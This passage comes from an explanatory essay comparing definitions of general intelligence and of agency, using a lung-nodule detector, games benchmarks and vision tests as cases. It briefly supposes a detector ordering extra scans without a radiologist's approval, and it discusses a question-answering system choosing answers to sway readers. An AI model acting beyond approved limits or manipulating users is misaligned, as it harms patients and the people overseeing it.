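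Agents that set their own subgoals come closer to deciding for themselves what matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes games with no instructions, in which the player must explore and work out what counts as winning. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. In a separate test, Astra could write code while playing a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols.

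Astra judged the patrols relevant to winning without being told they were, and it had to discover for itself how to win. But the designers had decided what counted as winning, and ARC Prize stresses that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

People also start with goals they didn't choose. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and their upbringing gave them many of their other goals. If a goal had to have no outside source to be someone's own, people wouldn't have any. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the origin of a goal matters less than what happens to the agent if it fails. An animal that can't find food dies, but losing a game doesn't harm a program.

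This answer works less well for the broken rib. The radiologist is judging that the fracture matters to the patient's goals, and the radiologist's own survival doesn't depend on it. Perhaps only a living being can truly care about the patient, but a program that had learned what matters to patients could still report the fracture.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that machines can imitate parts of this ability, but deny that they can truly improvise. They may mean that machines will fail in unfamiliar situations. Experiments can test that claim, and Astra's success in unfamiliar games is some evidence against it. They could instead mean that a machine that noticed everything a person would notice still wouldn't really be judging relevance. No experiment could refute that claim, but it also gives no reason to expect machines to overlook things.

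### Looking as a kind of action

A system that chooses its own observations is already acting. In the hidden-digit game, moving the window and naming the digit are both actions, and each move determines what the model sees next. The model has to use the result of each move to choose the next one, which fits the working definition of an agent even though the final output is only a digit.

The connection is easier to see in robots. *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) tests robots that control their own gaze while handling objects, some by turning a movable neck. *ActiveScale* (Li, 2026) describes a robot that changes its viewpoint when a fixed camera can't show what it needs. Programs can also learn where to look without rules written by designers. In *AffectSim* (2026), a simulation in which a program tries to recognise people's emotions, a learned way of choosing viewpoints scored 45.47 on a measure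 of accuracy, compared with 34.52 for a hand-designed rule.

Moving a window over a picture changes only the information the model receives, whereas other ways of looking have further effects. A nodule detector that could order a second CT scan whenever a result was uncertain might miss fewer cancers, but it would also expose patients to more radiation. If it ordered those scans without a radiologist's approval, the change that improved its perception would also make it less of a tool.

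## Whether superiority at one skill is general intelligence

The argument's third claim is that a system like the nodule detector is not generally intelligent. Enthusiasts conclude from the same success that general AI must be near. A hypothetical detector that finds every nodule and never raises a false alarm can test both views, because nobody could object that its skill falls short.

How intelligent this program would be depends on what "general intelligence" means. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in arguing that such a definition can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Four well-known definitions measure the perfect detector on very different scales.

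### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a stack of scans. The system observes something, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on how well it is doing. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

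Here π is the system and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ adds up the products for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

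Four made-up tasks with made-up weights show how the formula works.

| Task | Weight | Nodule detector | Button presser | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button that always pays | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Marking lung nodules | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Playing chess | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The generalist is mediocre at everything but scores about 0.56, higher than the nodule detector, which is perfect at its task and scores 0.125. A measure of general intelligence ought to rank them this way. But a program that can only press one button scores 0.5. If the generalist earned 0.5 of the reward at each task instead of 0.6, its score would drop to 0.47, below the button presser's. A specialist can therefore score well if its one skill carries a large weight.

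The weights are also open to dispute. K depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices, but ten bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No procedure can calculate K exactly, so in practice nobody can work out a real system's score.

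The nodule detector would still score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because a program that described how lungs and nodules vary from scan to scan would be very long. Even if the program took only 100 bits, its weight would be 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. On their measure, it is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because such a table is somewhat useful in almost every environment. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

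### Skill and the ability to learn

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is the wrong measure of intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as far as they like by building in their own knowledge or adding training data, without necessarily making the system better at learning anything else. Chollet's extreme example is a program with a huge table of situations in a video game and a good move for each. The program looks up the most similar situation and copies the move. With enough entries, it would play superbly, but it could not play any other game.

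One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. As a rough illustration, suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge reach 90% accuracy at a new task, one after 50 examples and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled at the task, but the first learned it a hundred times as efficiently.

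The perfect detector's accuracy would not count as intelligence under this definition. Once its developers have fixed its weights, it acquires no new skills, so it has no learning efficiency to measure. The training procedure behind it does acquire skills and could learn to find rib fractures, but it needs many examples. The academic detector described at the start needed 4,770 marked nodules. Chollet draws a similar line between an engineer who solves an IQ puzzle and the program in which the engineer writes down the solution, since only the engineer could go on to solve other puzzles.

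Researchers have turned this idea into tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a system takes to solve a game it has never encountered, and a system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on these games, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, is therefore better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score on nodules would be. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that solve Chollet's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

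Intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. A person who learned slowly but could eventually do almost anything could also reasonably be called intelligent.

### Breadth as a separate scale

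In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rates performance and breadth separately. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general.

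The perfect detector would be superhuman and narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's examples of that class, which include AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish. Existing nodule detectors would rank lower. Bodard and colleagues' program outperformed the average of 20 radiologists, which puts it above "competent" but doesn't show that it would beat all of them.

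*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two settings for breadth are too few, and propose five. The objection matters for a conversational model that can do thousands of things but still fails at others. The nodule detector gets the lowest breadth rating on either scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth in much finer detail. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated person. Its test covers ten abilities, each worth ten points out of 100, taken from a theory that underlies most major intelligence tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

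Four of the ten points for vision are for perception, which covers five tasks, from recognising everyday objects to spotting impossible events in a video. A system that is proficient at one of the five gets two points, and it has to be proficient at all five to get four. To count as proficient at recognising images, it needs more than 85% on ImageNet and 90% on a variant of it, and higher accuracy adds no points. A program that named everyday objects perfectly would therefore score 2 out of 100. The perfect nodule detector would score 0, because nodules are not everyday objects.

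GPT-5, a general model from 2025, got the same two points for perception as the perfect object classifier would, but it scored 57 in total. GPT-4 had scored 27 two years earlier. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with that gap and still have a kind of amnesia. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) both criticise adding up the points this way. If the total were instead the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product), GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero.

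Chollet would object to including some of the ten abilities at all. In his 2019 paper, he advises leaving out abilities that come from experience, such as reading and writing, because they are hard to tell apart from skills that developers can produce with more training data. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, also notes that tests of the ten abilities cover many areas but don't require a system to apply what it knows to new conditions.

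| Definition | What it measures | Result for the perfect nodule detector |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Close to zero |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Nothing to measure once training ends |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and breadth, separately | Superhuman but narrow |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Share of ten human abilities | 0 out of 100 |

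The third claim is therefore true of the nodule detector on all four definitions, because the detector does only one thing and can't learn others. Its ability to beat radiologists is irrelevant. The claim doesn't extend to every system that recognises images. GPT-5 also recognises images, but more than half of its score comes from abilities unrelated to vision.

### The first-step fallacy and the record since

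Someone can accept that a program lacks general intelligence and still see it as a sign that general AI is on its way. Dreyfus called this inference the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people had hailed as first steps towards more general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

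In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, listed what chess demands of a human player, including planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. He and others expected that a program would need the same abilities to win. But Chollet recounts that the chess program Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, and that neither the program nor its builders' knowledge was useful beyond similar board games. A machine can therefore play chess as well as people do without the general abilities that people use to learn it.

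Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as video games, and tasks with little. But he thought GPT-3's capacity for few-shot learning made it misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. When a user put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, GPT-3 would often continue the pattern without any retraining, an ability close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

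The record since then favours Ngo on this point. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from the same line of work, and their scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale show how quickly that work broadened. In 2019, Chollet judged that the neural networks of the day were little more than very large lookup tables, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that they do.

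Still, GPT-3 is poor evidence against the first-step fallacy, because it was never narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. It could already translate, summarise and answer questions. Its successors show that a system with some breadth can lead to one with more. Recognition programs are mixed evidence on whether a narrow system can do the same. The image classifiers of the 2010s did not grow into general systems, which fits Dreyfus's monkey analogy. The analogy does not fit the method used to build them, because many-layered networks also made modern translation and chatbots possible.

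Forecasts from both camps have gone wrong. Mitchell quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Ngo later argued that if chess and Go had turned out easier for machines than people expected, mathematics and physics might too. An objection from the other camp was that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics is open-ended. AI systems have since proved major mathematical conjectures, so that difference was less of an obstacle than it seemed.

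### How much a narrow success should change a forecast

Calling the inference a fallacy suggests that a narrow success is no evidence at all, which is too strong. A forecaster can ask how much likelier the success would be if general AI were near than if it were not, and use the answer to update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if general AI is near ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

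Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of general AI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. A company announces an excellent nodule detector. The forecaster thinks there was a 95% chance that such a detector would have appeared by now if general AI were near, and a 90% chance if it were not. The new odds are 0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.264, so the forecast rises from 20% to just under 21%.

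These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to put the second probability high. The developers had thousands of labelled scans, diagnoses confirmed by biopsies, and a measure of error that matched the task. They would have had all of these whether or not general AI was near.

Suppose the news were instead that a single system had learned dozens of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. The forecaster might give this a probability of 60% if general AI were near and 10% if it were not. The odds would rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the forecast from 20% to 60%. Success at a broad range of unfamiliar tasks is much stronger evidence because it is harder to explain if general AI is not near.

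Chess shows how this calculation can go wrong. Someone who shared Newell's view in the 1970s might have thought a computer chess champion 90% likely if general AI were less than ten years away and only 5% likely otherwise. If they had put the chance of general AI within ten years at 20% before Deep Blue won in 1997, they would have raised it to 82% afterward. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% was too low because, as Deep Blue showed, chess required less general intelligence than people had thought.

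A surprising success can therefore mean that AI is more advanced than expected or that the task is easier than expected. One way to tell which is to see what else the system can do. Deep Blue could only play chess, which strongly suggested that chess was easier than expected. Superhuman recognition programs could likewise only recognise, although Moravec's observation that perception was the hard part of AI had made their success look like a sign of broader intelligence.

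### Whether AI abilities share a common factor

One high score would be much better evidence of general ability if skill at one task usually came with skill at others. People who do well on one mental test do tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*, the general factor.

AI models show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that various AI abilities were highly correlated with the computing power used in a model's initial training. A company that spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at many things. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though, researchers have mostly debated general intelligence in AI without drawing on the literature about human tests. This makes it easy to miss the statistical point that a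 common factor describes a particular group of test-takers.

Suppose three general models take two tests, one on vision and one on mathematics, and score 30, 50 and 70 on both. The correlation between the tests is 1, so a model's vision score exactly predicts its mathematics score. Now add a vision program that scores 100 in vision and 0 in mathematics, and a mathematics program with the reverse scores. The correlation across all five falls to −0.72. The general models' scores are the same as before, but across the whole group a high score in vision now tends to go with a low one in mathematics.

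A forecaster can't infer anything about a nodule detector from a common factor among language models. The models resemble one another because their developers trained them on similarly broad data, and the detector had no such training.

Even general models vary in their strengths. *MarrBench*, the test of classic vision tasks, groups its 54 tasks into eight families, such as finding edges, tracking motion and restoring damaged pictures. The same three of the ten models took the top three places in every family, which looks like a common factor. But which families were easier varied from model to model, with an average rank correlation of only 0.30, where 1 would mean full agreement. GPT-6.1 Sol did best at finding edges, and Gemini 4 Argon did best on page layouts, where it beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 26 points.

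### Easy visual tasks that capable models fail

A broadly capable system might still lack some skill that people find easy. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps with 388 questions based on skills that children acquire early, such as following a line through a tangle, matching a shape to its shadow and finding the odd one out. Adults got 94.1% right, while the best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%. In a smaller pilot test, that model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. On the line-following task, people scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini scored 13.2%.

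These results are from early 2026, and the newest models would probably do much better. In a later test, HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28%.

Chen and colleagues suspect that models lose information when they have to put a picture into words. People tend to solve such puzzles by drawing on them, so the researchers also asked image generators to mark the answer on the picture. The generators showed promise at tracing lines and finding small differences but were still unreliable.

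*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported newer results in November. The researchers wrote 2,876 short-answer questions and kept a question only if three people independently got it right and nobody could answer it without the picture. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored 82.5% on shapes and charts but only 27.5% on counting.

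When asked to copy the word "cirto" from a cartoon speech bubble, Astra answered "Grito" all three times, the Spanish word for "shout", which would make sense there. It identified a panda hidden in a pattern of zigzag stripes as a cat in two attempts and a tiger in the third. Su and colleagues point out that a few examples can't show how common such errors are or what causes them.

The overall score is even easier to misinterpret, because Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for the models. Suppose a model can answer 950 of 1,000 simple questions, and the designers discard 900 of those 950. The model's score falls from 95% to 50%, although its perception is no worse. People score almost perfectly on the remaining questions because the designers also discarded those that people got wrong. HumanSightBench is therefore good evidence that the best models fail at some easy tasks,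 but its scores are a poor guide to how often they fail in everyday use.

### Mathematical proofs and coffee mugs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and the researchers again chose questions that most people could answer but at least one earlier model had got wrong.

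The best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were correct on 97.8% and 93.4% of individual attempts. People, who had only pen and paper, were correct on 90.8% of the questions they tried, one per group. Individual people therefore failed slightly more often than these models, which weakens the claim that the models fail at things every person can do.

Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model gets such questions right every time. Their strictest score is the chance that it answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Astra scored 92.4% and Fable 73.7%. If Astra's errors had been scattered at random, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it only about a 70% chance of getting 16 in a row, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions.

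Those questions are mostly visual. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors, but a second model sorted them again and got 72%. More time to reason didn't help much on visual questions. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its strictest score by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 on vision.

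People have the opposite profile. On the full set of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, at 76%. The models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. The models answered a smaller set of questions than the people did, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better.

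The contrast is starker at the highest level of skill. AI systems of the same generation have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers, and shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Computers have checked both proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

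The conditions differed. The systems that produced the proofs could use long, expensive runs, and a proof checker rejects every faulty step. The models in Kelly and colleagues' test could reason before they answered, but they had a single turn and no tools, and they got no feedback when they miscounted. Better conditions would narrow the gap but may not close it. On ActiveVision, the best coding agent could run its own image-processing programs and still solved only about half of the items.

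How hard a task is for people is a bad guide to what else a machine that has mastered it can do. We would assume that a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could count coffee mugs, because in people mathematical ability normally comes with ordinary eyesight. In current AI models, skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee the ability to count objects in a picture. Skill at perception doesn't guarantee other abilities either, since the nodule detector can find small spots in the lung but can do nothing else.

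The failures don't prove that these models lack general intelligence either. A blind mathematician can't count the mugs in a photograph but is still generally intelligent. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the mathematician could score at most 90 out of 100, because vision accounts for ten points. Legg and Hutter's definition, though, doesn't require any particular sense. Critics who cite the visual failures as proof that a model isn't general should say that they are using a definition that requires vision.

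### Specialists against a generalist

*MarrBench* compares programs built for particular vision tasks with general models, much as the made-up table of specialists and generalists does. On tracing the blood vessels in a picture of the retina, a specialist network scored 97.5 out of 100 and the best general model scored 18.8. Specialists also did better at working out which way up a picture should be (92.8 to 84.7) and at measuring motion between frames (60.3 to 57.4).

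Across all 54 tasks, however, Gemini 4 Argon, a single model, averaged 65.2. When the researchers used the best specialist or conventional program they had for each task, the average score was 24.6.

The comparison was unfair to both sides. The specialist programs could read the pixels directly, while the general models had to look at the picture and then write a program that drew the answer without access to the picture. Tracing hundreds of fine blood vessels that way tests drawing at least as much as vision. On the other hand, only seven of the 34 specialist programs had been designed for exactly the task they were given, and the rest were substitutes or rules of thumb. Most tasks also had just one or two test pictures. A better collection of specialists would score more than 24.6, but someone would have to build a new specialist for every new task.

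A hospital that wants to examine retinas should buy the retinal network, but the network's score of 97.5 on that task is no reason to expect it to do other tasks well. Making a specialist more accurate adds very little to its general intelligence. In the made-up table, raising the nodule detector's reward from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.0125 to its total, while teaching it to press the button correctly half the time would add 0.25. Genewein and colleagues may be right that machine intelligence lies on a continuum, but a system moves along it mainly by learning to do more things.

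A narrow system may or may not act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the test of ten human abilities leaves out autonomous action, so a system could score 100 and never do anything except answer questions. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, applies only to agents. Deep Blue, their standard example of a system with hardly any general intelligence, is an agent in their sense because it chooses moves to win. But that sense is very broad and would also cover the nodule detector.

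## What separates a tool from an agent

The argument's fourth claim is that a system like the nodule detector is a tool, not an agent. Testing this claim requires a narrower definition of an agent than Legg and Hutter's. Researchers have proposed several, and they disagree about whether a device as simple as a thermostat is an agent.

### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

Karnofsky drew his distinction in 2012 in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. He described tools and agents as programs that share a first step and differ in the second:

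Tool: calculate which action would score highest on some measure, then show the user the result and the reasons for it.

Agent: calculate which action would score highest on some measure, then carry it out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which first scores routes by distance and likely traffic. He thought programmers could choose the tool version whenever the calculation was a separate step, as it was in nearly all the software he knew. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates and their scores.

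Some critics objected that a program may have to gather data before it can calculate, and that gathering data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He also allowed that a tool could have a few safe ways to look things up, such as a web search, which makes the distinction between tools and agents a little less clear.

Under Karnofsky's definition of a tool, a person carries out the action, and the program has no goal of its own and so no reason to trick the user. A program can meet the first condition but not the second, because one that only answers questions might still choose its answers for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that even a question-answering AI needs goals, since it has to decide what to find out and how to think about it. Karnofsky found this too vague to count against his proposal,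 given how much existing software searches for good answers without pursuing anything further.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a finer division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, summarises for a reading group.

| Kind of system | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Pocket calculator |
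| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives | Self-driving car |
| Tool | Does its job without pursuing a goal | Google Maps |

The calculator is Bostrom's example and the map program is Karnofsky's. A commenter on Grace's summary suggested the robot and the car.

The categories overlap. An oracle could be a tool or a goal-directed agent restricted to answering questions. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky classed Karnofsky's tool as an oracle that makes plans and doesn't modify itself. Bostrom sees only a slight difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks a sufficiently capable system of any kind could more or less imitate the others.

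Grace suggests two scales for distinguishing tools from agents. Goal-directedness is how far a system acts on a set of preferences instead of just reacting or following rules. Oversight is how much say people have in what the system does while it runs. Less goal-directed systems usually have more oversight, because they need more direction from someone else. But Grace also imagines an "autonomous tool", a program that keeps reading scientific papers and turning them into popular books, without supervision and without aiming at any particular result.

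Neither scale measures how many things a system can do. A calculator is an oracle that is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

### Who carries out the action

The simplest criterion uses only the first of Karnofsky's two ideas. A system is an agent if its output changes something in the world before any person decides to act on it, and a tool otherwise.

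By this criterion, the nodule detector and the route planner are tools, while a driverless car and a coding agent (a program that edits files and runs tests to complete a programming task) are agents. A chess engine is a tool when a commentator uses it to analyse a game, and an agent when it plays online. A chatbot is normally a tool, but it becomes an agent if someone lets it send emails.

This criterion is easy to apply, and it establishes whether a person had a chance to stop the action, which is important. But it also makes a thermostat an agent, because a thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's approval. A lawn sprinkler on a timer would qualify too, even though it waters the lawn when it's raining. The criterion doesn't require the system to act for the sake of an outcome.

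### The intentional stance

Dennett, who told the story of the three robots, instead distinguished between ways of predicting what something will do (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). The physical stance means using the laws of physics and how the thing is built. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In his view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is more useful than the physical stance.

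Newton's laws explain the curve of a thrown stone and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't, so the stone isn't an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, included a network that could choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

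By the same reasoning, a chess engine, a driverless car and a coding agent are all agents. A chatbot might qualify during a long negotiation, but hardly when it translates a menu.

The intentional stance helps little in predicting what the nodule detector will do. Dennett's design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, works better here. The detector was built to mark nodules between 4 and 30 millimetres across, so we can correctly predict that it wouldn't report a 40-millimetre tumour, whereas "it wants to find cancer" suggests that it would. Similarly, once we know that a route planner displays the fastest route, attributing a desire to it explains little more.

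One consequence is that agency depends partly on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes Dennett's view as roughly that whether something is an agent depends on who is describing it, and that we can say only how well a description of it as an agent fits. For example, someone who could calculate a chess engine's every move from its code would not need to describe it as trying to win.

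### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that is closer to an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

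Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

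If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well before the change, but it would keep turning right afterward.

Kenton and colleagues also check why the behaviour changes. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to consider the cheese's location. A system that still changed its behaviour whenever the cheese moved would be responding to something other than the effect of its choice.

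The same steps work for the nodule detector. Its action is to mark a spot on a scan or leave it unmarked. The mark affects what the radiologist examines, and so whether anyone finds the cancer. Suppose a fault in the hospital's display software hides every marked spot instead of highlighting it. A system that knew about the fault and was trying to get cancers found would leave suspicious spots unmarked. The detector would still mark them, because its weights are fixed and its only input is the scan, so it is not an agent on this test.

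The result may change if the system under test includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration. The thermostat and its design process together therefore count as an agent. Training could adapt the nodule detector in a similar way if developers changed which answers counted as errors. Training couldn't adapt the detector to the faulty display, though, because the training examples contain only scans and diagnoses, not radiologists' reactions to marks. The developers would have to hear about the fault and change the program themselves.

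A driverless car is a harder case. Consider how far it must be from an obstacle when it starts to brake:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × grip × 9.8)

Grip is a number that depends on the tyres and the road. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), a car on a dry road with a grip of 0.8 needs about 14 metres to stop. On ice with a grip of 0.1, pressing the brake has a much weaker effect, and the car needs about 115 metres.

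A self-driving car that always brakes 20 metres before an obstacle will stop safely on a dry road but hit the obstacle on ice, so it fails the test even though it drives itself. A second car measures its grip from how the wheels respond, recalculates the distance and brakes much earlier, so it adapts to a change in what its brakes do. It might still fail if a mechanic reversed the steering controls, so a car can behave like an agent with respect to one kind of change and not another.

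Even for the second car, the result depends on how we describe it. Kenton and colleagues hold that a program trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once its developers stop updating it, although the training process is. By that standard, one could object that the car's braking rule never changed and that grip was just another input. They also accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. The car passes more easily if the model includes the company that retrains it after mistakes.

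Their reason for excluding frozen programs also fits language models less well. A chatbot has fixed weights, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes a file instead of saving it, it can recommend a different command. A coding agent may discover the change itself when a test fails. A chess engine that looks ahead using its own copy of the rules will change its play if someone edits that copy, but not if its opponent starts playing by new rules.

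### The Bayesian test

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation that uses only a record of what a system does. They compare two ways of explaining the record. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that links each situation to an action. The other treats it as an agent that usually chooses the best action for some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely,

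probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is how probable the recorded behaviour is if the system is an agent, and D is how probable it is if the system is a device.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of that exact path was about 12 in a million for an agent and 13 in a billion for a device, which gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. The method also classified following the walls as the behaviour of a device, although an onlooker might have thought the triangle was trying to avoid them.

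A system doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still qualified because a simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to get it there.

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted this path better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent could have only one goal, but the agent explanation fitted much better when they assumed that an agent could switch goals. The path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on what the observer assumed about agents. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and the subtitle of their paper calls their definition relative.

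Kenton and colleagues object that the test is based only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could be mistaken for an agent. They add that the test reveals little about a system with very few possible actions. Because it favors short, goal-based explanations, the test might also classify a good nodule detector as an agent, even if the detector only ever filled in a report. Like AlphaGo's network, the detector has a long mechanical description, and "it tries to match the confirmed diagnoses" is much shorter.

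### Seven systems under four criteria

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and a Go program, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and trained programs in general. The other entries in this table apply their definitions to systems they did not test.

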